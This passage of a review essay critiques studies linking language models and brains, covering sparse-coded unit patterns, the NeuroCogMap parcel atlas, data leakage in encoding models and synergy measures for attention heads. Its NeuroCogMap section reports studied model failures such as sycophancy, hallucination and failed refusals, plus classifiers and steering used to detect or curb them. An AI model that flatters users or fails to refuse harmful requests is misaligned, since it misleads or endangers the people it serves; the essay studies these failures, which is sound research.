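$X$ contains the time series of all units, $D$ contains the 64 patterns, and $A$ contains the weight of each pattern in each unit. The second term penalizes nonzero weights, so that only a few patterns describe each unit, which independent component analysis does not require. Each unit was then assigned to the group of the pattern with the largest weight, which gives about 2,000 units per group in a Llama model. The patterns explained about 50% of the variance in the Llama units and 60% in the BERT units.

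The team then used the 64 patterns as features in an encoding model for each listener. Each pattern's brain map contained the voxels where its weight was consistent across listeners. The team compared these maps with 17 known brain networks using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared voxels divided by the sum of the two voxel counts. A map of 1,000 voxels and a network of 500 that share 300 would score 0.4. One pattern in Llama 3 was associated with higher activity in the language network and two salience networks, and with lower activity in the lateral visual cortex.

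Sun and colleagues describe no test on held-out data. This matters because ordinary regression on 64 unrelated series would explain about 21% of the variance in a noise signal of 300 images, though the penalty in their regression would reduce this. Testing for consistency across listeners doesn't rule out chance matches. All 59 people heard the same story, so their brain activity followed much the same time course, and a pattern that matched it by chance would match it in nearly everyone. Shifting the patterns in time and recomputing the maps would show how often such matches occur.

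The same networks appeared in the maps of all four models. This could mean that the models are organized alike, or that the maps mostly reflect the story and the listeners. Sun and colleagues did not include an untrained model, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

### The trend from Llama 1 to Llama 3

The team also concludes that brain-like organization becomes more pronounced in more capable models. They observed that more of the maps in advanced models involved identical sets of networks, and that Llama 3's maps involved fewer networks overall. Their main numerical evidence comes from the patterns that went with higher activity in the lateral visual cortex and lower activity in the language network. They correlated these patterns with each other and measured how much the correlations varied:

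| Model | Patterns | Pairs of patterns | Standard deviation of the correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 5 | 10 | 0.2141 |
| Llama 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.1765 |
| Llama 2 | 6 | 15 | 0.1603 |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.0233 |

Sun and colleagues interpret the decline as a better balance between diverse computation and consistent specialization. Llama 1 and Llama 2 hardly differ, so the trend depends on three correlations in Llama 3. If these came from a distribution as wide as Llama 2's, they would be this close together about one time in 40. That would be modest evidence if the team had planned this comparison, but they could have examined many other groups of patterns.

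The choice of patterns is also partly arbitrary. Multiplying a pattern and all its weights by −1 leaves the objective above unchanged but turns "visual up, language down" into "visual down, language up". Whether a pattern belongs to the group could therefore depend on the sign the algorithm gave it.

Alignment may also stop growing as models become more capable. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, followed eight models through 34 stages of training. They concluded that formal linguistic competence, such as grammar, describes the human language network better than functional competence, which includes reasoning and world knowledge. A model that improves mainly at reasoning may therefore become no more similar to that network.

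### The 270 parcels of NeuroCogMap

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) grouped the features of sparse autoencoders. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Gemma 2, and did most of their analysis on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The autoencoders for that model have 16,384 features in each of 26 layers.

The team recorded the features' activity on answers to questions from many benchmarks and averaged it over each sentence. They removed features that were rarely active or responded too broadly, then clustered the rest by how similarly they responded. A small penalty discouraged clusters from spreading over distant layers. They call the clusters parcels, after the regions of a brain atlas, although a parcel has no location and can include features from several layers.

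They tried between 10 and 300 parcels and chose 270, which had the highest combined score. Three-fifths of that score came from how distinct and accurate the parcels' descriptions were, mostly as judged by a language model. The choice of 270 therefore partly reflects which level of detail produced the best descriptions.

To measure coherence, the team used an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, to compare the meanings of the ten texts that most activated each parcel. The average similarity was 0.638 within parcels and 0.433 between them, and the reported test statistic implies that similarity was higher within than between for all 270 parcels. This comparison checks that the clustering worked, since it grouped features that responded to the same sentences. In a harder test on 40 held-out datasets, a language model predicted from the descriptions alone which parcels would be active,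 and it did better than with random clusters, groups of neurons or keywords.

### Wiring and coupling between parcels

The NeuroCogMap "structural connectome" comes from the autoencoders' weights. A feature's decoder direction $d_f$ is the vector that it contributes to the reconstructed residual stream, and its encoder direction $e_g$ is the direction to which it responds. The connection from feature $f$ to a feature $g$ in a later layer is the cosine of the angle between them:

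$$s(f \to g) = \frac{d_f \cdot e_g}{\lVert d_f\rVert\,\lVert e_g\rVert}$$

The connection between two parcels is the average over all such pairs of features. A high value means that what the first parcel represents would tend to activate the second. Two features for the same topic in neighbouring layers would also have a high value, because the residual stream carries information forward, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the second parcel computes something new from the first. The formula also omits what the attention heads and MLP blocks do between the layers.

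To measure functional coupling, Sun, Lu and colleagues correlated the parcels' activity over the tokens of each answer. They then applied the Fisher transformation, $z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which makes differences between correlations easier to compare. They acknowledge that coupling alone does not establish directed influence, so they interpret it together with the structural connectome.

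Answer length is a possible confound here, as in Zheng and colleagues' graphs. In an answer of 12 independent tokens, the transformed correlation between two unrelated parcels has a standard deviation of about 0.33.

### Signatures of failure

The team compared good and bad answers for four kinds of failure: hallucination, social bias, failure to refuse harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving in to the user's opinion). On TruthfulQA, a parcel labelled "Veracity-Check Module" was more strongly coupled to an "Affirmation Detector" in truthful answers, by 0.57 (P = 0.0087). Two parcels for geographical facts were more strongly coupled in hallucinated answers, by 0.68 (P = 0.026). The 270 parcels form 36,315 pairs, and about 940 of these would reach P = 0.026 by chance. If the reported P values are not corrected for multiple comparisons, single connections like these are weak evidence.

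The differences in activity also depend on the question set. The parcel "Country Identification" was more active in hallucinated answers on TruthfulQA, by 39.28, but more active in truthful answers on NQ-Open, a set of direct factual questions, by 39.66. The team interprets the first result as retrieval without enough checking and the second as a failure to coordinate retrieval. Both explanations are plausible, but the team proposed them after seeing the results.

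A classifier trained on the signatures could detect failures in new answers. Its average AUROC for hallucinations was 0.681 in the smaller Gemma and 0.840 in the larger one. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random bad answer as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing gives 0.5. For failed refusals, it was about 0.99. But the classifier analyses completed answers, and a refusal uses very different words from a set of harmful instructions, so this score may partly reflect the wording. The classifier also combines six measures of activity with six of coupling, so the scores do not show how much coupling contributed.

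Interventions give better evidence that the parcels matter. The team steered the model by adding the decoder directions of some parcels to the residual stream and subtracting those of others. In the smaller Gemma, this raised the refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 38.3% to 98.6%. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so the result needs a matching test on harmless requests. Steering also improved factual accuracy on three sets of questions.

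In another test, suppressing the parcels linked to an ability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. This test is partly circular because the team had used the effects of steering to choose the links. All of these interventions changed the activity of parcels but not the connections between them, so they test the parcels' influence on the output and not whether the coupling matters.

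### Predicting activity in the cortex

For the comparison with the brain, Sun, Lu and colleagues used recordings of eight people listening to long autobiographical stories. They trained ridge regressions on all the stories except one and tested them on that one. The scores are averages over ten language-related regions of the cortex:

| Features used for the prediction | Correlation with the measured signal |
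|---|---|
| Word rate | 0.123 |
| Word2Vec (one fixed vector per word) | 0.158 |
| BERT | 0.219 |
| Gemma hidden states, "context" version | 0.361 |
| Gemma hidden states, "standard" version | 0.367 |
| NeuroCogMap parcels | 0.407 |

The parcels did best. Their largest gain over the standard hidden states was in a left parietal region (0.268). In a second experiment, in which ten people made a series of choices, the parcels scored 0.355, compared with 0.344 for the best alternative.

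The gain for stories is real on this test, but its cause is unclear. The parcels may do better because they provide only 270 features, compared with 2,304 in a Gemma hidden state, and a regression with fewer features is less likely to overfit. They also combine information from many layers, which could help. Grouping the same autoencoder features at random into 270 sets, or reducing the hidden states to 270 principal components, would show whether the functional grouping accounts for the gain. The statistical test treats the ten regions as the sample, so it doesn't show that the gain would recur with other listeners or another story.

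The team also tested whether brain regions with similar descriptions were best predicted by parcels with similar descriptions. The region descriptions were based on a large database of published studies. The correlation was 0.774 in the right frontoparietal control network and 0.225 in the left default network, and it was not significant in the other four cases. Because this test compares verbal summaries, it reflects the activity itself only indirectly.

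### When the test data leak

Confidence in encoding models comes partly from a 2021 study by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues, which compared 43 language models on three brain datasets. GPT-2 XL did best, models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted the brain data better, and untrained transformers did surprisingly well. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* and traced much of these results to how the original study divided its data.

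In one of the datasets, people read passages of three or four sentences. Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences to training and test sets at random, so a test sentence often had neighbours from its own passage in the training set. Brain signals change slowly, so nearby responses are similar partly for reasons unrelated to the text. A regression can gain accuracy by predicting something close to the neighbours' responses.

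Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contains no information about the words. It gives each passage its own set of features, with similar values for neighbouring sentences. With shuffled train-test splits, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three datasets. When they held out whole passages instead, the baseline's score necessarily fell to zero because its features are specific to each passage. GPT-2 XL's score also fell but stayed well above zero.

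They also calculated how much of GPT-2 XL's success the baseline could account for:

$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{baseline}}}{R^2_{\text{GPT-2 XL}}}$$

If GPT-2 XL explains 10% of the variance, the baseline explains 8%, and the two together explain 11%, then GPT-2 XL adds 3 points to the baseline and $\Omega$ is 70%. With shuffled data, $\Omega$ was over 80% for the passages, over 50% for recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, and nearly 100% for a set of stories.

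The leak inflated the scores and also changed how the layers ranked. For the passages, the layers that scored best with shuffled data tended to score worst with whole passages held out, with correlations between −0.60 and −0.86 across the 48 layers. The link between next-word prediction and brain prediction also disappeared among models that take context into account.

### Position, word rate and untrained models

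Confounds can remain even after a proper split removes the leak. Hadidi and colleagues built another baseline from the position of each stimulus within its passage, sentence or story and the number of words the person read or heard for each brain response. This baseline accounted for over 98% of what an untrained GPT-2 XL could predict on each dataset. The success of untrained models is therefore poor evidence that the transformer architecture is brain-like. Even with random weights, GPT-2 XL receives the position of every token, and a regression can use that information.

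Trained models explained some brain activity that simpler features did not, but less than their scores suggest. For the passages, position, word rate and GloVe (which gives each word one fixed vector) together accounted for over 85% of what GPT-2 XL explained. Adding GPT-2 XL to them significantly improved the prediction in only 3.4% of voxels. For the electrode recordings, position and word rate alone accounted for over 80%.

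Position can also be related to meaning. In the electrode recordings, activity rises over the course of a sentence, perhaps because the person is building up its meaning. Hadidi and colleagues say they cannot separate this meaning from position in these data.

NeuroCogMap avoids the leak because the team held out a whole story. Its baselines include word rate but not a positional signal or an untrained Gemma. Hadidi and colleagues note that an earlier study found positional signals in the first 100 seconds of stories and excluded that part from testing. The same exclusion would be easy to apply in NeuroCogMap.

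### Replies to the criticism

In an open review of an earlier version (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase agreed that shuffled splits undermine core results of the 2021 study. But he worried that readers would overgeneralize, since the studies he checked mostly held out continuous stretches of data or entire stories, and the link between next-word prediction and brain prediction had been reproduced in larger datasets with natural stories. He also suggested that the small set of brain areas in the analysis might favour simple baselines.

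Hadidi and colleagues accept much of this in the published version. They found that only one of 28 studies using other datasets had shuffled splits, and they say their work is not a blanket critique of the field. They add that limited, noisy data may disadvantage large models against simple baselines.

Parra's results support a real connection with language. He compared 19 language models with three models of similar design trained on proteins, and found no alignment for the protein models. Removing positional information from the language models lowered brain scores by up to 0.4. Parra takes this as a sign that sentence structure matters, but the scores would also fall if they depended on position as a confound. He used some of the same passages as Hadidi and colleagues and does not specify whether he held out whole passages.

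*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to predict brain activity poorly while still modelling language well on the same texts. These models became worse at linguistic tasks, especially those on meaning and syntax. The paper concludes that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. Alignment and competence may instead both depend on the same information about the text, so that removing it harms both.

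In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) trained Pythia models to arrange their internal representations of sentences like the fMRI responses to those sentences. The models' similarity score rose from 0.10 to 0.34, but it still reached 0.31 when the training targets were paired with the wrong sentences. Rahbar found no improvement in grammar from training on the real brain data.

### From prediction to organization

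If a model predicts brain activity well on new stories, beyond every simple baseline, it contains information that the brain also represents. However, when the predictions come from ridge regression, the score depends very little on how that information is arranged among the model's units. If the coordinates of a hidden state are rotated, rotating the regression weights in the same way gives the same predictions with the same penalty. Apart from the effects of scaling individual features, a model with clearly separated groups of units would therefore get the same score as a rotated copy in which every unit mixes all the groups.

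The model that best predicts the data may not be the right one. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) used 20 vision models to simulate human judgements, then fitted all 20 to each simulated dataset. The model that had generated a dataset did not always fit it best.

Both studies described here fixed the groups before the regression, so the grouping can affect the score. To support a claim that the model and the brain are organized similarly, these groups would still have to predict better than random groups of the same units, and the relations between groups would also have to match. If two groups correspond to two brain regions, the coupling between the groups should help predict how strongly the regions are coupled, including in parts of the story where word rate and position are constant.

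Sun, Lu and colleagues do not claim that Gemma and the brain are biologically equivalent, or that a shared label implies the same computation. In their example, people must memorize information and recall it later, whereas a language model can just retrieve the information if it is still in the context window.

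## Synergy and redundancy between attention heads

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) set out to test directly whether the parts of a model combine their information into something new. Correlation graphs and encoding models do not test this. The researchers looked for information that two attention heads carry only as a pair. They conclude that training gives language models a "synergistic core" in the middle layers, much like one in the human brain, and that this core drives performance.

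### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the amount by which learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. If $Y$ is a fair coin toss and $X$ reveals the result, $I(X;Y)$ is 1 bit. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, it is 0.

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, splits the information that two sources provide about a target into four parts. Redundancy $R$ is what each source provides by itself. Unique information, $U_1$ or $U_2$, is what only one source provides, and synergy $S$ is what the sources provide only together:

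$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$
$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2$$

Suppose two sources are copies of one random bit, and the target is that same bit. Each source alone provides 1 bit of information about the target, and both together still provide only 1, so all of it is redundant. Now suppose the sources are two independent random bits and the target is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Given only one source, the target is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so that source alone provides no information. Both together determine the target, so the whole bit is synergy.

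The two copies have a correlation of 1, while no two of the three variables in the XOR example are correlated. A correlation graph would therefore link the redundant variables but have no edges between the synergistic ones.

Most cases are less clear-cut, because there are three equations for four unknowns. Researchers have to define one of the four quantities themselves, usually the redundancy. A common choice is minimum mutual information (MMI), which Adam Barrett proposed:

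$$R = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\}$$

*Measuring Integrated Information* (2018) explains that, under MMI, synergy is the extra information that the weaker source adds once the stronger one is known. It can arise from relationships simpler than XOR, such as addition. Suppose the target is the sum of two sources and some noise, all three independent and normally distributed with the same variance. Each source alone provides 0.29 bits about the target and both together provide 0.79, so MMI gives a redundancy of 0.29 bits and a synergy of 0.50.

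Rearranging the equations gives

$$S = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y) + R$$

so a definition that overstates redundancy overstates synergy by the same amount.

### Following information through time

For units that change over time, the team used an extension of this method that Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*. The sources are two units at one step, and the targets are the same two units at the next step. The quantity to divide up is everything that the pair's present reveals about its future:

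$$I(X^1_t, X^2_t;\; X^1_{t+1}, X^2_{t+1})$$

At each of the two steps, information can be redundant, unique to unit 1, unique to unit 2, or synergistic, which gives 16 terms. For example, the term $U_1 \to U_2$ is information that is present only in unit 1 at the first step and only in unit 2 at the second.

Mediano and colleagues illustrate the terms with pairs of random bits. In one system, unit 2 copies unit 1's previous value, which is pure $U_1 \to U_2$. In another, unit 1 becomes the XOR of the two previous values, which is pure $S \to U_1$. In a third, both units take new random values at every step, but whether they match never changes. Neither unit's value alone predicts either unit's next value, but the pair still passes on 1 bit, all of it $S \to S$.

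An older measure of integrated information subtracts the information each unit carries about its own future from the information the pair carries about the pair's future. It equals 1 bit for all three systems, so it cannot distinguish them.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use only two of the 16 terms. They call persistent synergy ($S \to S$) "synergy" and persistent redundancy ($R \to R$) "redundancy".

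### From head outputs to a ranking

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave each model 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories that range from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue in which one character comforts another. The model generated 100 tokens per prompt. At each token, they recorded the length of each head's output vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They acknowledge that this is a simplification. A head that produces the vector (3, 4) at one token and (5, 0) at the next has a length of 5 both times, although its output has changed considerably.

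With generated text, unlike the fixed passages of Zheng and colleagues, each head can influence its own next value through the token it helps to choose. This is an advantage because every unit's present state then has at least some way to affect every unit's future state. However, the decomposition includes only the previous step, whereas attention uses all earlier tokens. Mediano and colleagues warn that their framework may miss important effects in systems where the future depends on more than the present state.

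The researchers then calculated persistent synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads (8,128 pairs in a model with 128 heads) and averaged them over the prompts. For each head, they averaged the values of all the pairs it belongs to. They ranked the heads from lowest to highest, once by synergy and once by redundancy, and subtracted each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank. A head ranked 90th in synergy and 20th in redundancy would score 70. Finally, they averaged the scores in each layer.

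The scores are based on ranks, so they do not measure how much synergy a model has. Some heads will rank highest even if all the synergies are tiny.

### A core in the middle layers

The scores were highest in the middle layers of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and also of DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models have many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. For this model, the team analysed the outputs of the experts instead of the heads. They call the early and late layers, where redundancy dominates, the "redundant periphery". This pattern fits a common view that early layers assemble tokens into words, middle layers do the more abstract processing, and late layers prepare the output.

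In Pythia-1B, the layers' scores showed no clear pattern at the start of training, and the peak in the middle layers emerged gradually. The architecture stayed the same during training, so it cannot produce the peak by itself.

Next, the team treated the synergy values as one weighted graph of heads and the redundancy values as another. They compared modularity and global efficiency, which is the average of the inverse path length over all pairs of nodes:

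$$E = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}\frac{1}{d_{ij}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of nodes and $d_{ij}$ is the length of the shortest path between nodes $i$ and $j$. In every model examined, the synergy graph had higher efficiency and the redundancy graph had higher modularity.

The analysis closely follows a brain study by Andrea Luppi and colleagues, *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (2022). They found high synergy in the default mode and executive control networks, which support complex thought and are linked by some researchers to a "global workspace" where streams of information meet. Redundancy was high in sensory and motor regions. The brain's synergy network was also efficient, its redundancy network was modular, and humans had more synergy than other primates.

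Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues could therefore compare models and brains on the same measures, which Bhandari and colleagues did not do for birds and small mammals. Luppi, Mediano and Rosas co-wrote both studies. But any bias in the measures would affect the results for both models and brains, and could make them look alike.

### Disrupting the core

To test whether the core matters, the team first removed heads in order from most to least synergistic and measured the KL divergence between the intact and damaged models' predictions. Both models received the text that the intact model had generated, so that their texts could not diverge and amplify early differences. Removing the most synergistic heads first changed the predictions more than removing heads in random order. This held in all four models, including DeepSeek, where the units were experts rather than heads.

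In a second experiment, they added random noise to the weights of the 25% of heads with the highest scores and tested the models on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell much more than when they added noise to the most redundant heads or a random set. Noise in the redundant heads reduced accuracy the least, as one would expect if other heads carried the same information.

These effects on performance are real, but they could come from the heads' depth instead of their synergy. The random heads came from the whole model, and the team describes no control that used random heads from the same layers. Suppose a model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and the top quarter fills eight neighbouring layers in the middle. Noise in these heads would leave no intact attention in those eight layers, while noise in a random quarter would leave about 24 heads intact in every layer. The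 model may compensate more easily for the second kind of damage, whatever the heads do.

The comparison with redundant heads has the same problem, since most redundant heads are in early and late layers. A fairer control would disturb randomly chosen heads, matching the number in each layer of the synergistic set. If some layers belong entirely to the core, one could still test whether the more synergistic heads in a layer matter more than the others in that layer.

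Based on their result, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that some earlier studies could delete middle layers without much loss because those studies tested tasks that do not require integration. If so, deleting the same layers should do much more damage to tasks that require several facts together than to equally difficult tasks that do not. Their own experiment used only mathematics, so it does not test this prediction.

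### Training half of the heads

The team also tested whether training the core improves a model more than training other heads. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning on the training problems of MATH, updating only the more synergistic half of the heads, the more redundant half, or a random half. They ran each version five times, for 5,000 steps per run. Training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy, with an effect size (Hedges' g) of about 1.4 over the random half and about 5.0 over the redundant half.

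Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual runs, with a correction for small samples. With five runs on each side, a g of 1.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 in an ordinary t-test, so the advantage over random heads is uncertain. The advantage over redundant heads is very unlikely to be chance, but g does not show how large it is in practice. If the runs had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, a g of 5 would mean an improvement of about 1.1 points. For each run, the team also reported whichever of six checkpoints did best on the benchmark, which tends to raise the scores of versions with more variable results.

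Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, produced no significant difference between the three halves. Bhandari and colleagues also found no advantage in updating selected parts of a model over updating a random set. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain the contrast with reinforcement learning by citing earlier findings that it promotes generalization while supervised fine-tuning promotes memorization. But the supervised training used a different collection of problems, OpenMathInstruct-2, so the data changed along with the method. The final test also used the benchmark that supplied the problems for reinforcement learning, and a test on a different kind of problem would better measure generalization.

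The halves again differ in depth as well as in synergy, so updating middle-layer heads may simply be more effective than updating early and late ones.

### Two heads that never interact

The measure can be checked on a case with an obvious answer. Suppose two heads never influence each other and have nothing in common. Each head's output length gives $I$ bits of information about its own next value and no information about the other head. All the information is then unique and stays in the same head, so $U_1 \to U_1$ and $U_2 \to U_2$ should each be $I$, and the other 14 terms should be 0.

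MMI gives a different answer. The calculation starts with 16 overlaps, one for each combination of sources and targets. "Either" in the table below means information that is available from unit 1 and also from unit 2, and "both" means the two units taken together:

| Now | Next: either | Next: unit 1 | Next: unit 2 | Next: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 0 | 0 | 0 | $I$ |
| Unit 1 | 0 | $I$ | 0 | $I$ |
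| Unit 2 | 0 | 0 | $I$ | $I$ |
| Both | $I$ | $I$ | $I$ | $2I$ |

The top-left entry is the smallest of the four mutual informations between one unit's present state and one unit's next state. Two of these are 0, so the entry is 0. In the top right, MMI wrongly counts $I$ bits as shared. Each unit provides $I$ bits about the pair's future, so the minimum is $I$, but unit 1's bits are about unit 1 and unit 2's bits are about unit 2. The same error occurs in the bottom left, with present and future exchanged.

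Each overlap is the sum of its own term and all the terms below it in the framework's ordering, or lattice, in which redundancy is lowest and synergy highest. One therefore finds the terms by subtraction, starting from the top left. For example, the overlap between unit 1 now and both units next is $I$. It includes $R \to S$, which is $I$, and $U_1 \to U_1$, which is also $I$, so $U_1 \to S$ has to be $-I$ to make the sum correct. The complete result is:

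| Now | Next: $R$ | Next: $U_1$ | Next: $U_2$ | Next: $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | $I$ |
| $U_1$ | 0 | $I$ | 0 | $-I$ |
| $U_2$ | 0 | 0 | $I$ | $-I$ |
| $S$ | $I$ | $-I$ | $-I$ | $2I$ |

The 16 terms add up to $2I$, as they must, but persistent synergy is also $2I$ and persistent redundancy is 0. Two unrelated heads therefore appear purely synergistic on the two terms the study uses.

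If the heads differ in predictability, with $I_1$ bits for one and $I_2$ for the other, the same steps give a persistent synergy of $2\min\{I_1, I_2\}$. If a head's length is normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.8 with its previous value, the previous value gives 0.74 bits of information about the current one. Two unrelated heads like this would have 1.47 bits of persistent synergy, more than the 1 bit in Mediano and colleagues' third system, whose bits really do carry information only as a pair.

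At the other extreme, two heads whose lengths are always identical have a persistent redundancy of $I$ and a persistent synergy of 0. The measure can therefore distinguish heads that vary together from heads that vary separately, but high persistent synergy does not show that two heads combine anything.

The false synergy disappears when the terms are added together. Mediano and colleagues propose a revised measure of integrated information, $\Phi_R$, that includes all the synergy and transfer terms. It takes what the pair predicts about its future, subtracts what each unit predicts about its own future, and adds back the smallest of the four mutual informations between either unit's present state and either unit's next state. For the two unrelated heads this is $2I - 2I + 0 = 0$, because the negative terms cancel the positive ones. The error comes from reading $S \to S$ without the other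 terms. Repeating the analysis of language models with $\Phi_R$ would avoid this error, although $\Phi_R$ also counts information that only moves from one head to another.

### Which definition the study used

The study probably used MMI, although its Methods section gives a different redundancy function, Williams and Beer's original $I_{\min}$. That function compares the two sources separately for each possible value of the target, then averages the smaller amounts. The team says it used the software of Mediano and colleagues, and the documentation for the Python version, Imperial MIND Lab's *phyid.calculate.calc_PhiID*, lists MMI as the default. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, also state that the study used MMI, and Rosas is one of the study's authors.

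If two switches are independently set on or off at random and never change, each provides 1 bit about the pair's future state, whichever state that is, so $I_{\min}$ counts 1 bit as redundant. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) reports that Harder and colleagues objected that $I_{\min}$ conflates "sameness of amount" with "sameness of information". They proposed that independent sources should have no redundancy about a target that consists of both of them.

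Mediano and colleagues defend MMI on the grounds that many other definitions reduce to it when the variables have bell-curve (Gaussian) distributions. But according to *Measuring Integrated Information*, Barrett derived this result for a target with one variable, and the paper extended the formula to several variables for its calculations. Here the target is the future of two heads, which has two variables, and the error in the worked example arises in this two-variable case.

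Mediano and colleagues also repeated their analyses with another definition, called common change in surprisal. Across 1,053 data sets, the two versions of $\Phi_R$ had a correlation of 0.95. This is good evidence that $\Phi_R$ is robust, but weaker evidence that persistent synergy is, since persistent synergy can be large when $\Phi_R$ is zero.

By default, the software also treats the data as Gaussian, so the information it measures depends only on variances and correlations. The correlations are all zero in the XOR example and in Mediano and colleagues' third system, so the Gaussian version would find no information in either. If Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues kept both defaults, their analysis could not detect the textbook cases of synergy, but would find a lot of synergy between unrelated heads whose outputs change slowly.

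BraiNets' *hoi.metrics.SynergyphiID*, the documentation of a different software package, gives a simpler synergy formula and attributes it to Luppi and colleagues. The formula takes the information that both sources together provide about the pair's future and subtracts the information that the better source provides alone. For the two unrelated heads, this gives $I$ instead of $2I$, which is still too high.

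A newer definition gives zero synergy for two heads that never interact. For each link between a source and a target, Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026), in *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*, construct a version of the system without that link. They define synergy as the KL divergence between the real system and the closest blend of these versions. If two heads never interact, the first head has no link to the second head's future, so the version without that link is identical to the real system and the synergy is 0. Liardi and colleagues say that existing decompositions remain underdetermined, with many competing measures. They apply their own to mammalian brains and financial markets, among other systems, and it would be worth applying to attention heads.

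### Whether persistence could explain the core

The worked example shows that a synergistic core could appear without any interaction between heads. It does not prove that the core is an artefact, because real attention heads do interact. If all the heads were independent, ranking them by average persistent synergy would amount to ranking them by how well each head's current value predicts its next one. The middle layers would rank highest if their heads' outputs changed slowly and separately. The early and late layers would look redundant if their heads' outputs varied together, perhaps because they respond to the same features of the current token.

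The pattern's absence at the start of Pythia's training is compatible with this explanation, because training could easily change how steady the heads' outputs are and how closely they vary together. The graph results are also compatible with it. If all heads were independent and equally predictable, every pair would have the same persistent synergy. The synergy graph would then connect every pair of heads directly and have no communities, so it would have high efficiency and low modularity. Redundancy would be concentrated in groups of heads that vary together, so the redundancy graph would have high modularity.

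The human results could have a similar source, because fMRI signals change slowly and their past values therefore predict their later values well. Regions could form a core and a periphery because they differ in how slowly their activity changes, or in how closely it follows that of other regions.

A simple control would test this in language models by pairing one head's series from one prompt with another head's series from a different prompt. The two series cannot have interacted, but each keeps its persistence. If the middle layers still had the highest scores, interaction would not be needed to explain the core. If the peak disappeared, the case for real synergy would be much stronger.

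The same control would show how much of the measured synergy comes from using short recordings. A 100-token response has 99 steps between consecutive tokens. Even if a pair's present activity did not predict its future activity, the Gaussian estimate of the total information between present and future would average about 0.03 bits. Averaging over more responses of the same length would not remove this bias.

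The interventions can test whether heads with high scores matter more for mathematics than other heads at the same depth, whatever the scores measure. If they do, that would be a useful finding even if the scores mostly reflected persistence, but it would not show that the heads matter because they combine information.

### Two meanings of integration

Riedl and Rosas defend the framework and treat the synergistic core as one of its successes. They argue that researchers use words such as "synergy" and "emergence" so loosely that no one can dispute their claims, and that information decomposition can fix this. They also point out that the decomposition separates two meanings of "integration". A system can be integrated because its parts all carry the same information, as two copies of a bit do. This is redundancy, which they call "integration-as-oneness". A system can also be integrated because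 its parts contribute different things to a joint result, as the inputs of an XOR do. This is synergy, or "integration-as-cooperation".

Riedl and Rosas openly acknowledge the limits. The study of attention heads measures only pairs, so it cannot detect information that three or more heads carry jointly. For example, if a target is 1 whenever an odd number of three random bits are 1, any two of the bits give no information about it, but all three determine it. A full decomposition is intractable for six or more sources because the number of terms grows so fast, and a language model has hundreds of heads or more. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis of heads leaves out the model's MLP blocks.

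Riedl and Rosas propose guidelines that would address several of the problems above. They ask researchers to show that synergy does not come from autocorrelation (a series' correlation with its own past), a shared cue or too little data, and to compare it with a suitable null model. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not describe a null model that preserves each head's autocorrelation. The guidelines also include testing the method on systems with known answers. One of these, UNQ, has a target that consists of two independent sources, like the two switches. Riedl and Rosas note that UNQ distinguishes MMI from a rival definition.

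They mention that MMI can assign redundancy to uncorrelated sources, and connect this with "mechanistic redundancy", which arises from how a system processes its inputs. This explanation makes sense if two independent inputs feed into one output and each can provide information about it. It does not justify the redundancy in the example of the two heads, where the inputs are never combined.

The choice of target is another difficulty. By Riedl and Rosas's criterion, behaviour is emergent only if the system has synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. The persistent synergy of two heads is information about their own next output lengths, which may have little to do with the task. The model's answer could be used as the target instead. Suppose a model adds two random digits, with one head bringing in the first digit and another the second. Neither digit alone gives any information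 about the last digit of the sum, but together they determine it, so the synergy is 3.3 bits. If the content of the two heads' outputs had this relation to the model's answer, and disrupting either head made the answer wrong, the heads would be supplying separate pieces of information that the model integrates.

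## What co-activation can and cannot show about integration

Apart from the work on synergy, the studies infer integration from hubs, short paths and high participation in graphs of shared activity. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London explains in detail why neuroscientists read brain networks this way, but his explanation depends on physical connections, which a correlation graph does not contain.

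### Shanahan's connective core

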